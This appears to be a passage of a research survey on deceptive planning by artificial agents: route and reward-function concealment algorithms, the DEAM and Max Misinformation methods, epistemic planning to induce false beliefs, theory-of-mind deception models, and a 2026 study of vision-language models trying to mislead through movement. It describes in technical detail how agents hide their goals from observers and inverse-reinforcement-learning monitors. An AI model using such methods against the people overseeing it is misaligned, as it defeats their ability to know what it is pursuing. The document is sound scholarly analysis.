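A planner can choose the moves of all the agents in a team together. In one test, two agents shared 1,500 units of energy and could use up to 450 of them for deception. The planner used a weighted sum but also excluded joint moves that would exceed this limit. When one agent needed four times as much energy to move as the other, the more efficient agent made the larger detours. In another test, two pairs of robots each carried a rigid bar, and one pair feinted towards the other pair's door before going through its own. In a simulated volleyball attack with no fixed roles, three players ran towards the false side of the court while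 a fourth kept the real attack open.

The number of possible move sequences grows quickly when agents plan jointly. An agent with four possible moves has 64 three-move sequences, but four such agents have almost 17 million joint ones. The paper suggests discarding unpromising sequences early, or letting agents plan separately when their costs don't depend on one another. Its tests show the paths the planner produces but don't measure what an observer or a person would infer from them.

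### What determines the price

The position of the decoys can affect the length of a route more than the choice of planner does. In the 2017 example, the decoy-first route was nearly twice as long with the distant decoy as with the nearby one. When Bernardini and colleagues let routes reveal the destination slightly earlier, the routes sometimes became much shorter, because a fork that was easier to reach had become close enough to use.

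Keeping the destination secret for longer increases the cost, but only up to a point. The chart shows Takahashi and Fukunaga's results for the grouping method on game maps with eight candidate destinations. The left-hand column shows how long the destination had to stay secret, as a multiple of the length of the shortest path. Each block represents about 10 percentage points of extra cost.

```
Secret     Hidden among     Hidden among     Hidden among
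lasts      2 places         3 places         5 places

 0.1         1%               2%               6%  █
 0.3         3%              10%  █           20%  ██
 0.5         8%  █           19%  ██          37%  ████
 1.0        19%  ██          42%  ████        79%  ████████
 5.0        22%  ██          63%  ██████     164%  ████████████████
10.0        23%  ██          64%  ██████     187%  ███████████████████
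```

The curves flatten once the agent has passed every place in the group, because nothing after that can reveal the secret stop. Hiding a stop among five places requires an especially long route here because eight candidates can't form two groups of five. To protect all eight, the planner has to put them in one group, and the complete route must cover them all.

The chart also shows how much deception a deadline allows. An agent that can take a route about 20 per cent longer than necessary can hide which of two places it will stop at for the length of a direct journey, which of three for half that long, or which of five for three tenths of it. These are averages, so an agent with a firm deadline has to check its own map. It may have no time to deceive at all, like Savas and colleagues' simulated driver in Manhattan with a 30-minute limit.

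## 2021 to 2026: learning agents that hide their reward function

Some agents have no final destination but value some areas more than others. Chirra and colleagues give the example of rangers who patrol a reserve to monitor its animals. Poachers who work out which areas the rangers value most will know where to find the animals.

A reward function can give each area a separate value, so it can describe both the convoy's goal and the rangers'. An agent that can hide its reward function can therefore hide a destination, a set of priorities or a task with no end point.

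In 2021, Liu and colleagues described this problem as one in which the agent tries to earn a lot of the real reward while making it hard for the observer to tell which of several candidate reward functions is real. A belief-induced reward like Ornik and Topcu's could combine the two aims, but it would require choosing a weight for deception, and the resulting policy would be best only if the observer reasoned as the planner assumed. Liu's team instead proposed two simpler rules, the *ambiguity model* and the *irrationality model*.

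### Keeping several reward functions plausible

The ambiguity model needs a Q-function for each candidate reward function, prepared in advance. At each step, the agent does three things:

1. It discards any action that takes it further from the real reward.
2. It works out what a naive observer would believe after each remaining action.
3. It takes the action that leaves the observer's entropy highest.

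The formula printed for the third step has the wrong sign and would pick the lowest entropy, but the surrounding explanation makes clear that the agent maximises entropy. The formula for the first step is meant to compare an action's Q-value with that of the previous action, but it also adds the Q-value from the start of the journey, so it would discard almost nothing when the reward at the destination is large.

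Suppose the convoy is bound for the embassy and has reached a crossroads by a route that was optimal for all three destinations. Each road from the crossroads is 2 kilometres long, and the convoy loses 1 point per kilometre. The first three columns of numbers show how many points the convoy would waste by taking each turn, under each candidate reward function.

| Turn | Airport | Embassy | Hospital | Probability of the embassy | Entropy (bits) |
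|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Straight on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Right | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Back | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.58 |

The agent rules out turning left or back because either would take the convoy further from the embassy. It then goes straight on, because turning right would reveal its goal. A left turn would have misled the observer most, but its entropy is no higher than a right turn's. The model also calculates the entropy only one step ahead, so it can't plan a feint that would mislead the observer later.

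As the agent gets closer to its goal, some decoys become implausible whatever it does, and trying to keep all of them plausible makes it zigzag. The agent therefore leaves a decoy out of the entropy calculation when an action leads away from it, and can include it again later. In one example, the agent drops three decoys at three successive turns and takes a shorter path than it would without this pruning.

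### Behaviour that suits no goal

An observer who expects efficiency learns little from an agent that isn't being efficient about anything. The irrationality model takes advantage of this. It scores a path's irrationality as 1 plus the smallest amount of reward the path wastes under any of the candidate reward functions. At the crossroads, turning left or right scores 1, going straight on scores 2 and turning back scores 5. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

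(1 − α) × Q-value for the real reward + α × irrationality

where the Q-values are scaled so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If α is 0.1, the convoy turns right and drives to the embassy. If α is 0.3, it turns back.

Unlike the ambiguity model, this rule doesn't require every step to make progress. On one map with α at 0.3, the agent lingered in a corner far from any goal before heading to its destination.

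### What the models achieved against a program

Liu and colleagues tested both models on 40 grid maps and 10 Pacman maps. A naive goal recogniser estimated the probability of each candidate at nine points along each path. The table shows the average simulation score, which is the probability of the leading decoy minus that of the real reward function.

| Agent | Average simulation score |
|---|---|
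| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity model | −0.16 |
| Irrationality model, α = 0.3 | −0.13 |
| Irrationality model, higher α | −0.009 |

A perfectly ambiguous agent would score zero, because every candidate would be equally probable. By that standard, the ambiguity model closed only a third of the gap between honesty and perfect ambiguity, and its difference from the honest agent was barely significant (p = 0.04). The more irrational agent almost reached zero. (The paper gives its α as 0.5 in one place and 0.6 in another.)

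This made its journeys much longer, some more than four times as long as the honest path. The ambiguity model needed fewer steps than either version of the irrationality model. Its paths were slightly longer on maps with five goals than on maps with three, because more decoys pulled it off course. The paper suggests that an agent with many possible decoys might do better using only some of them.

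### What it achieved against people

The human study used the 40 grid maps. Liu and colleagues recruited 69 people online and told them that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each participant saw 38 pictures showing the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a path and estimated how likely each goal was.

After a quarter of the path, people identified the goal little better than chance, even when the agent was honest. Overall, they were less accurate than the program, probably because it can calculate the shortest routes exactly. The deceptive agents did best on maps with five goals. On maps with three goals, the ambiguity model gave no benefit after three quarters of the path. People identified its goal slightly more often than the honest agent's, but the difference was less than 3 percentage points and may be noise.

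Early in the journey, people on average rated a decoy as more likely than the honest agent's real goal, which the program never did. The paper suggests that participants distrusted a direct approach because they expected a feint. That is plausible, but every participant had received the warning, so the study can't separate the effect of suspicion from ordinary errors. Chen and colleagues later compared people who knew about the deception with people who didn't and found no consistent difference.

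The study also had little data for each path, since each of the 480 pictures received only five or six judgments on average. Participants earned $4 for about 12 minutes' work and lost nothing by guessing wrong, whereas a guard who misjudged a convoy might lose a great deal.

### Why the ambiguity model fails when an agent learns by trial

On the grid maps, the ambiguity model got its Q-functions from value iteration, which calculates the value of every action in every state from a full description of the MDP. An agent without such a description has to learn its Q-values by trying actions and observing the results, so they become accurate only for the states it visits often.

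Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found a problem with the ambiguity model, which trains a separate honest learner for each candidate reward function. Each learner explores the area around the direct route to its own goal, but the deceptive path usually runs between those routes, so the agent relies on Q-values for places that no learner has explored well. It may then take steps that neither deceive anyone nor bring it closer to its goal, and on some maps it never arrives.

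Liu's Pacman agents learned their Q-functions by trial and error, but they estimated each Q-value from general features of the situation. This may have protected them, because it gives an estimate even for places an agent has never visited.

The remedy is the *deceptive exploration ambiguity model* (DEAM), which trains all the learners together on the path that the deceptive agent takes:

1. Each learner proposes the action it considers best for its own reward function.
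2. The program discards proposals that don't make enough progress towards the real goal.
3. It picks one of the others at random, favouring those that leave the observer with higher entropy.
4. Every learner records what happened and the reward its own function would have given, and later learns from that record.

DEAM chooses among only a few proposed actions at each step, so it also works when the possible actions are unlimited, such as moving at any speed in any direction. It may miss the most ambiguous action if no learner proposes it.

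The random choice in the third step matters early in training, when the Q-values are still inaccurate. If one learner's Q-values are much larger than the others', the other learners' proposals look like serious mistakes under that learner's reward function. This makes the posterior lopsided and lowers the entropy of those proposals, so an agent that always chose the proposal with the highest entropy would keep following the same learner. Lewis and Miller start with a fairly random choice and favor high-entropy proposals more strongly as training goes on.

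On the same 40 grid maps, DEAM's paths were about 1.1 times as long as the shortest ones, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model when it learned by trial. In a chart of the training, the ambiguity model's ratio is about 4, perhaps because of runs in which the agent never arrived. The allotted training was 2.4 million steps with three goals and 3 million with five. DEAM settled on a stable path after about 70 per cent of it, while the ambiguity model was still erratic at the end. DEAM hid its goal about as well as the original ambiguity model with value iteration.

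An agent that gets lost can look deceptive, because the observer never becomes confident that it is heading for a goal it doesn't approach. This is why the ambiguity model had the lowest real-goal probability late in the journey in a continuous version of the task. A measure of deception therefore means little without the path cost and the share of journeys that succeed.

### Racing a pirate

In a second test, the observer was a pirate that tried to intercept the agent as it delivered an asset to its goal. The pirate moved towards whichever goal seemed most probable. Both began at random places and made one move at a time. The table shows how often the pirate caught each agent on the grid maps.

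| Agent | Caught |
|---|---|
| DEAM | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity model with value iteration | 57.1% |
| Honest | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity model, learning by trial | 79.5% |

Deception helped less than Lewis and Miller had expected. Sometimes a detour made the real goal seem less probable but still the most probable of the candidates, so the pirate kept going the right way while the agent lost time. At other times, the pirate mistook a decoy for the real goal, but the decoy was on the pirate's way to the real goal, so the mistake didn't send the pirate off course.

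DEAM can't avoid either mistake because it doesn't account for the pirate's position. Suttle and colleagues later found the same weakness in planners that reward ambiguity or exaggeration for their own sake.

### A policy that works on maps it has never seen

Liu's and Lewis's agents have to learn each map separately, so a closed street or a new destination requires more training. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler trained policies that can be used on another map without retraining.

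The agent uses a graph neural network, which describes each node of a graph with a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using those of neighbouring nodes. The network applies the same calculation at every node, so it can handle a graph of any size. The agent sees only the nodes within a few steps of its position. Each node's description has four numbers: whether the agent has been there, the distance to the real goal, the distance to the decoy and the time left.

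In training, the agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 if it ran out of time. It also earned a deception bonus at each new node, but lost all its bonuses if it ran out of time. For exaggeration, the bonus was the amount by which the decoy's posterior probability exceeded the real goal's in Savas and colleagues' observer model.

That observer's measure of ambiguity gave the learner too weak a signal far from the goals, so Fatemi and colleagues used distances instead. With one decoy, the bonus is

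1 − |distance to decoy − distance to real goal| / distance between the two goals

This is 1 when the agent is equally far from both goals and 0 when it is at either one. It is easier to learn from, but as with the distances in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, a high score doesn't necessarily mean the observer is undecided.

The training set had six maps, three of 8 by 8 squares and three of 16 by 16. For every journey, the program drew a new start, real goal, decoy and time limit. The limit ranged from just enough for the shortest path to enough for a visit to the decoy first, so the agent learned how much deception each limit allowed. After training, the user can make a journey more or less deceptive by changing the limit, even while the agent is moving. The agent takes a shortest path when it has no extra steps, and its feints grow larger as the extra steps increase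 from 30 to 60 to 90.

The policies also worked on larger grids and in a simulated forest. In the forest, the agent moved along a graph that it could build from the trees within sight, made of lines equally far from the nearest trees. When the decoy moved halfway through a journey, the agent sometimes took an S-shaped path, feinting first towards the decoy's old position and then towards its new one.

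The evidence for this transfer is mostly pictures of individual paths. Fatemi and colleagues chose the starts and goals on the new grids by hand to show the policies at their best, and didn't test the paths on people. All the tests had a single decoy. The agent also needed more than local knowledge of the grids, because calculating each node's distance to the two goals required the whole map, while straight-line distances were enough in the forest.

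### Observers who watch many journeys

All these agents try to hide a reward function during one journey. An observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning watches many journeys and looks for a reward function that would explain them all. The observer can consider any reward function and doesn't need a list of candidates. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes deceptive reinforcement learning as the dual of inverse reinforcement learning, because the agent chooses behaviour that makes the inference fail.

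Chirra and colleagues argue that methods for a single journey are little use when a convoy makes repeated journeys. However well the convoy disguises its route, each journey ends at its real destination, so an observer who has seen several knows where it goes. Cao and colleagues found that the ambiguity model and DEAM also lose their effect if the observer learns between journeys. But an agent like the rangers, which visits many places and values them differently, may still have something to hide.

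Chirra's team proved that maximising the entropy of an agent's policy doesn't hide its reward function. The team also objects that Liu's models don't guarantee a minimum reward, so the user has to find a suitable setting by trial and error.

### Paying an agent to visit the wrong places

Their remedy, *Max Misinformation*, gives the agent a second reward function, the *anti-reward*, which is high for actions that a good policy would avoid. The agent maximises the expected anti-reward while keeping its expected real reward at or above a minimum. If the MDP is known, this is a linear program. Otherwise, the agent can learn from a weighted sum of the two rewards while the training algorithm adjusts the weight until the real reward meets the minimum.

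There are several ways to construct an anti-reward. One is to take a policy that is close to optimal but gives every action some chance, and use the negative logarithm of each action's probability. Suppose rangers choose one of three areas, A, B and C, to patrol each day. The areas are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the rangers need an average of at least 2.5. A nearly optimal policy might choose them with probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which gives these anti-rewards:

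| Area | Real value | Anti-reward | Days there, entropy method | Days there, a Max Misinformation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 62% | 75% |
| B | 2 | 2.1 | 27% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 4.1 | 12% | 25% |

Both policies average 2.5. A poacher who counts the patrols can infer the correct ranking from the entropy method's policy, but would conclude from the other policy that C is worth more than B.

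Max Misinformation doesn't always produce such a misleading policy. In this small example, every policy with an average of 2.5 earns the same anti-reward, so the planner could also split the days evenly between A and B. The poacher would then know that C is the least valuable.

Chirra and colleagues tested the method on observers who knew exactly how often the agent took each action in each state, and measured the correlation between the rewards these observers recovered and the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the recovered rewards rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

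| Task | Entropy method | Max Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated MDPs | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 by 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 by 10 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Four Rooms, 9 by 9 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Four Rooms, 13 by 13 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Cyber security | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Frozen Lake and Four Rooms are grids in which each square has its own value, much like areas on a patrol. In the cyber security task, an administrator switches between network configurations to frustrate attackers. The entropy method hid the rewards better in this task, although Max Misinformation did better in every task according to the paper's summary of these results. With another kind of anti-reward, the correlation in the cyber security task rose to 0.46. No single anti-reward worked best everywhere.

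The advantage over a method that adds noise to learning for differential privacy was small. The correlations were 0.30 and 0.31 in random MDPs, 0.03 and 0.09 in Four Rooms, and 0.05 and 0.11 in Frozen Lake.

Max Misinformation also makes individual actions easier to predict because its policies always take the same action in the same state. An agent can avoid this by preparing several policies with different anti-rewards and choosing one at random for each journey. Since each policy earns the required minimum, the mixture does too.

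The team also tested two observers who knew about the deception. Both grouped the places the agent visited into clusters and assumed that some clusters were meant to mislead. One kept only the most visited cluster, and the other kept one at random. Both did worse than an observer who assumed the behaviour was honest. These two strategies are weak, but a better-informed observer might infer more from the same data.

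### Choosing what the observer should believe

Max Misinformation makes the observer's conclusions less accurate without specifying what they should be. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, distinguish three aims:

- *Diversionary* deception leads the observer to any wrong conclusion about the agent's goals.
- *Targeted* deception leads to one particular wrong conclusion.
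- *Equivocal* deception makes a real goal and a decoy seem equally likely.

Like Savas and colleagues' linear program, their planner chooses how often the agent takes each action in each state, but later visits count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on similar frequencies, so changing them changes what the observer infers. The planner maximises the expected reward plus a deception term weighted by β. For diversionary deception, this term rewards distance from the optimal policy's frequencies. For targeted deception, it penalises distance from frequencies that would suggest the chosen decoy. For equivocal deception, it penalises the squared gap between visits to the real goal and visits to the decoy.

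A weight like β is normally hard to choose, but here it comes with a limit on the lost reward. The optimal policy is always one of the planner's options, so the deceptive policy must score at least as well once the penalty is included. In the equivocal case:

deceptive reward − β × (its gap)² ≥ optimal reward − β × (optimal policy's gap)²

Since the deceptive policy's own penalty can't be negative, the reward it loses is at most β times the square of the optimal policy's gap. If the optimal policy already visits the real goal and the decoy equally often, equivocal deception loses no reward. The other two aims have similar limits, also proportional to β.

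The test used a network of five machines, some real and some decoys. An attacker watched 500 histories of 500 steps each, used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate each machine's value, and attacked the one with the highest estimate. The table shows the results of 100 runs with one real machine, against an attacker who used a neural network to recover the rewards. The last column gives the lowest share of the optimal reward across two versions of the test with different numbers of real machines or chosen decoys.

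| Deception | β | Attacks on the real machine | Attacks on the chosen decoy | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 or 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | – | 98.0% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 99.9% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | 64 | 99.98% |

Targeted deception was the most reliable, and every higher β in the test gave the same result. Diversionary deception was less predictable. At a β of 0.9, the attacker chose the real machine in 42 runs, about twice as often as if it had picked one of the five machines at random. Equivocal deception also gave the attacker better odds than a random choice, because it narrowed the search to two machines.

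The limits on lost reward were conservative. With two real machines and a β of 0.4, the limit for diversionary deception was 33 per cent of the reward, but the measured loss was below 2 per cent. To guarantee keeping 80 per cent of the reward, a user would have to set β below about 0.24. At 0.2, the attacker still chose a real machine in a third of the runs.

Deception also carried an unusually small penalty in this test, because a decoy machine could imitate a real one while its rewards and costs were only 1 per cent as large. A convoy, by contrast, burns as much fuel per kilometre on the way to a decoy as on the way to the embassy.

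Kim and colleagues also used two other kinds of inverse reinforcement learning, and found values of β that misled all three. But all three learn from how often the agent visits each state, and assume those visits reflect its true reward function. The team left studying attackers who expect deception for future work.

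## 2019 to 2026: planning to give another agent a false belief

The observers in the earlier sections mostly tried to work out where an agent was going or what it valued, but deception can concern anything, such as whether a used car is safe. Wagner and Arkin's robot planted tracks to mislead a seeker about where the robot was hiding. A general planner needs a way to set any belief in another agent's mind as a goal.

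*Epistemic planning* allows this. In ordinary planning, a goal is a list of facts about the world, such as "the package is in the blue car". An epistemic goal can also include what agents know or believe:

- The package is in the blue car.
- Ben believes it is in the red car.
- Ben believes that Ann believes it is in the red car.

The last line is a *nested belief*, a belief about a belief. Its depth is 2 because it contains "believes" twice. It requires the deception to go unnoticed, since Ben has no reason to suspect Ann of hiding the package's location if he thinks she shares his belief.

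### Moving a package, seen and unseen

Suppose Ann is a courier who wants to move a package from a red car to a blue one. Carl, a driver, doesn't know where the package is, and Ann has to tell him. Ben, an informant, works in the garage. Anyone in the garage sees and hears what happens there. People believe what they are told unless they already believe something else.

The table shows the situation after each action in three possible plans.

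| Plan | Action | Package is in | Carl believes | Ben believes | Ben believes that Ann believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Start | Red | – | Red | Red |
| Seen | Ann moves the package | Blue | – | Blue | Blue |
| Unseen | Ben leaves | Red | – | Red | Red |
| | Ann moves the package | Blue | – | Red | Red |
| | Ann tells Carl | Blue | Blue | Red | Red |
| Overheard | Ben leaves, Ann moves the package, Ben returns | Blue | – | Red | Red |
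| | Ann tells Carl | Blue | Blue | Red | Blue |

Ann achieves her whole goal if she moves the package and tells Carl while Ben is away. If Ben is there when she moves it, she needs a further trick. In the overheard plan, Ben still believes the package is in the red car, because he already had a belief about it, but he now knows that Ann disagrees, so he might check the blue car. A planner would accept this plan if the goal didn't include the nested belief.

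The table shows the situation as Ann understands it. If Ben watched through a window without her noticing, she would still think the unseen plan had worked. Ben would know where the package was and that Ann thought he didn't know.

### Turning beliefs into ordinary facts

Bolander's *Epistemic planning* describes a version that replaces the states of ordinary planning with models of the worlds each agent considers possible. This can express almost any situation, but the general problem is undecidable, so no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists.

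Muise, Belle and colleagues showed in *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (2015) how an ordinary planner can solve a restricted version of the problem, and they extended the method in *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (2021). Their program plans from one agent's point of view and turns every belief, up to a chosen depth of nesting, into a single fact that is either true or false. "Ben believes that Ann believes the package is in the red car" is one such fact.

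An ordinary planner doesn't know how these labels are related. It could, for example, let Ben believe both that the package is in the red car and that it isn't. The program therefore adds effects to each action before planning begins:

- If an action adds a belief, it also adds whatever follows from that belief and removes anything that contradicts it.
- If an action removes a belief, it also removes any belief that would imply it.
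- If the planning agent is unsure whether an action has a certain effect, it stops ruling that effect out. For example, if Ann doesn't know whether Ben trusts her, she can no longer assume after speaking to him that he rejects what she said.
- Each action has a condition for noticing it, such as being in the garage. Agents who believe they meet the condition also learn the action's effects.

The designer only has to describe moving the package once, and the last rule determines what Ben learns if he is present. Muise and colleagues proved that a plan for the translated problem also solves the original one, and that a complete planner will find a plan if one exists.

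In Grapevine, one of their tests, agents move between three rooms and tell whoever is present their secrets, or lie about them. The planner can be asked to make agent *a* believe *b*'s secret while *b* believes that *a* doesn't. This could happen if *b* tells the secret to a third agent, who later tells *a* in another room.

However, the planner works as if it controlled every agent. It can include "Ben leaves" in Ann's plan as if she could order him to go, whereas a real deceiver would have to find a pretext or wait. It also can't represent beliefs that contain "or". It can record that Ben considers each car possible, but not that he is sure the package is in one of the two.

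### What each level of nesting costs

Each level of nesting multiplies the number of statements by twice the number of agents, because the program can put "believes" or "considers it possible" in front of a statement for each agent.

In a test called Corridor, agents walk between rooms and announce a secret, truthfully or not, to anyone within earshot. With three agents, the two basic statements (the secret is true, or it is false) lead to 12 statements at depth 1, 72 at depth 2 and 432 at depth 3. These 518 statements and 40 facts that don't need nesting make 558 facts in total. The table shows the total number of facts for each problem and the time taken to translate and solve it.

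| Agents | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 facts, 0.13 s | 558 facts, 0.82 s | 18,702 facts, 59 s |
| 5 | 62 facts, 0.17 s | 2,262 facts, 4.8 s | 222,262 facts, out of memory |
| 7 | 70 facts, 0.20 s | 5,950 facts, 16.3 s | Out of memory |

Every plan the program found had eight actions, so the extra time came from the number of beliefs, not longer plans. Muise and colleagues report that most of the interesting uses they found need a depth of only 1 or 2.

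Other planners work directly with possible worlds or complex belief formulas. One, EFP 2.0, hardly slows down as the depth increases, but it took 57 minutes to solve a Grapevine problem that Muise's program solved in 9 seconds. Most of that difference came from irrelevant facts. With these removed by hand, EFP 2.0 took 14 seconds, and it was then faster than Muise's program on a problem with a simpler goal. The planner in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) can handle "or". It ran out of memory on the smallest Grapevine problem, but Muise and colleagues call the comparison unfair because they had to give it a description of over 12,000 lines, while their own program needed fewer than 100.

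*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated homes, still translates goals such as "one agent knows that another knows the bowl is on the table" into ordinary planning. These goals concern knowledge, which can't be false, so deception requires a planner that handles beliefs.

### When the target may not trust the deceiver

Carl believed Ann because he had no earlier belief and the rules gave him no reason to doubt her. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) made trust part of the deceiver's decision in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

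In their example, a car dealer wants a customer to buy a BMW that the dealer believes is unsafe. The customer asks whether it is safe. The dealer knows that the customer will want the car if it is, and simulates both answers:

1. If the dealer says the car is unsafe and the customer believes it, the customer won't want the car.
2. If the dealer says it is safe and the customer believes it, the customer will want the car.

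Only the lie leads to the desired belief, so the dealer estimates its chance of success:

estimated success = customer's trust × dealer's skill at judging that trust × dealer's confidence in its model of the customer

If all three are 0.8, the estimate is 0.51. A *reckless* deceiver lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a *cautious* one only if it is at least 0.75. A *credulous* customer believes the answer if their trust is at least 0.25, and a *sceptical* one if it is at least 0.75. In this example, a reckless dealer would lie, and even a sceptical customer would believe the lie.

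The dealer's model of the customer has to be right too. If the customer also cares about the price, they may believe the lie and still not want the car.

Customers who don't trust the answer assume that the opposite is true, which leads to four possible outcomes:

| Dealer's answer | Customer trusts it | Customer distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| "It is safe" (a lie) | Wants the car | Doesn't want the car |
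| "It is unsafe" (the truth) | Doesn't want the car | Wants the car |

If the customer's trust is only 0.4, the estimate falls to 0.26, so a cautious dealer tells the truth. A sceptical customer takes this for a lie, infers that the car is safe and wants to buy it. Sarkadi and colleagues call this *unintended deception* and conclude that scepticism can help a deceiver.

The estimate is never higher than the customer's trust, so in this model a lie can fail only if a reckless dealer meets a sceptical customer whose trust is between 0.25 and 0.75. Cautious dealers rarely lie, because even if all three values are 0.9, the estimate is only 0.73.

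Unintended deception depends on the assumption that a distrustful listener believes the opposite of what they are told. A customer who ignored the answer would still not know whether the car was safe. The study also assumed the values for trust, skill and confidence, and didn't test the model on people. But different simulations, in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, also found that too much suspicion can be harmful. Overly cautious agents wrongly concluded that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and did worse as a result.

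A dealer could exploit a sceptical customer's distrust by deliberately telling the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues left this out because the dealer would need a deeper model of the customer's reasoning.

### Feigning interest to get a lower price

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studied how such deeper models affect deception through actions. In its simulation, a buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice, infers what the buyer likes and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then has to buy one. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

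Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5 points to the buyer, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5. The buyer loses 1 point per step. For simplicity, assume that buyers always take the better option, although the simulated ones sometimes choose at random.

| First choice | Value minus distance | Later price of an orange | Value minus price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
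| Apple | −0.5 | About 5 | About 4.5 | About 4 |

A naive buyer takes the orange. The seller infers from how far the buyer walked that the orange is worth at least 9 to them, and charges accordingly. A buyer who anticipates this inference takes the apple instead, which loses 1 point at first but lowers the price of the orange by about 4.

A more sophisticated seller knows that such a buyer would take an apple 1 step away whichever fruit they preferred, so it ignores the choice and prices both fruits equally. In this example, the buyer still pays about 5 for the orange. The seller no longer has a false belief about the buyer's preference, but it still can't tell which fruit the buyer prefers.

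The seller's scepticism limits what an even more sophisticated buyer can do. When a buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the sceptical seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer likes it and raises its price. The buyer can then use only small tricks, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues conclude that each further level of reasoning is likely to bring less benefit, at least in settings like this one.

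Strouse and colleagues rewarded their agents for hiding information, but these buyers only maximise what they gain from the fruit. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind alone doesn't produce the deception. The buyer also needs a reason to mislead the seller, which here is the conflict over the price.

### Yes-or-no beliefs and probabilities

The naive observer in the convoy example assigns probabilities to the convoy's possible destinations but has no beliefs about what the convoy's planners think. A planner that uses only these probabilities can therefore make a decoy look likely, but can't require that the deception go unnoticed. A belief goal can require this, and it can be about anything the designer describes.

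However, planners such as Muise's don't represent degrees of belief, so Ann can't weigh a 5 per cent chance that Ben will return early against having to follow a longer plan. Ben also learns only what the rules specify. A cost-based observer who saw Ann carrying the package towards the blue car would start to suspect that it was her destination, but Ben would suspect this only if the designer had written a rule for it.

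Alon's buyers and sellers have both nested models and probabilities, but the computation grows quickly with the depth of nesting. The number of planning problems each agent must solve is the number of possible opponent models raised to the power of that depth, so ten models and a depth of 3 give 1,000 problems. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) stops at beliefs about beliefs, citing earlier evidence that deeper reasoning brings little benefit.

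A small difference in depth of reasoning can still matter. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains that an agent can't generally infer the intentions of an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does, although it may notice that something is wrong.

### Language models that have to mislead by moving

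*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, can plan actions that create a false belief. Two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, and only the first agent knows which box contains a reward. It has ten rounds to help or mislead the second agent through its movements, gaze and facial expressions, and the two also speak in every third round. At the end, the box closest to the second agent opens.

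Yan and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, each with 50 trials per condition. Most couldn't produce movements and glances that consistently pointed to either box. Instructing a model to consider the other agent's beliefs made no reliable difference. A system with a separate, hand-designed module for modelling beliefs succeeded in every condition, which shows that the task is possible.

The scores depend on more than the ability to deceive. The second agents often failed to respond even to clear signals, so a good deception could have no effect. Some models also favoured one box regardless of what the other agent did, so their scores depended on where the reward was. All the models were open and had at most 15 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

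## 2019 to 2026: observers who expect to be deceived

Most path planners assume an observer who can't distrust a route, unlike Sarkadi and colleagues' car buyers, who could distrust what a dealer told them. From 2019, researchers gave observers reasons to doubt a route and ways to act on that doubt.

### Doubting odd behaviour

Some formulas become more confident when behaviour is strange, as Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula does when the convoy takes a long detour. Masters and Sardina tried to correct this in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019). Their recogniser measures how irrational the behaviour looks and lowers its confidence accordingly.

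The observer doesn't know the real goal, so it has to judge the behaviour by the goal that best explains it. One simple measure divides the cost of the best route to that goal by the cost of the lowest-cost complete route that includes everything the observer has seen. The ratio is 1 for an efficient agent and approaches 0 for one that wanders endlessly. The table uses it as β, the constant that sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be.

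| Distance driven to the junction | β | Airport | Embassy | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (direct) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The agent's route now matters again because it affects the observer's confidence, but the ranking of possible goals stays the same. A convoy bound for the embassy still makes the airport look most likely, though the observer is less sure. Since an agent can lower the observer's confidence just by wandering, this kind of doubt makes it easier to leave the observer undecided but harder to convince the observer of a wrong goal.

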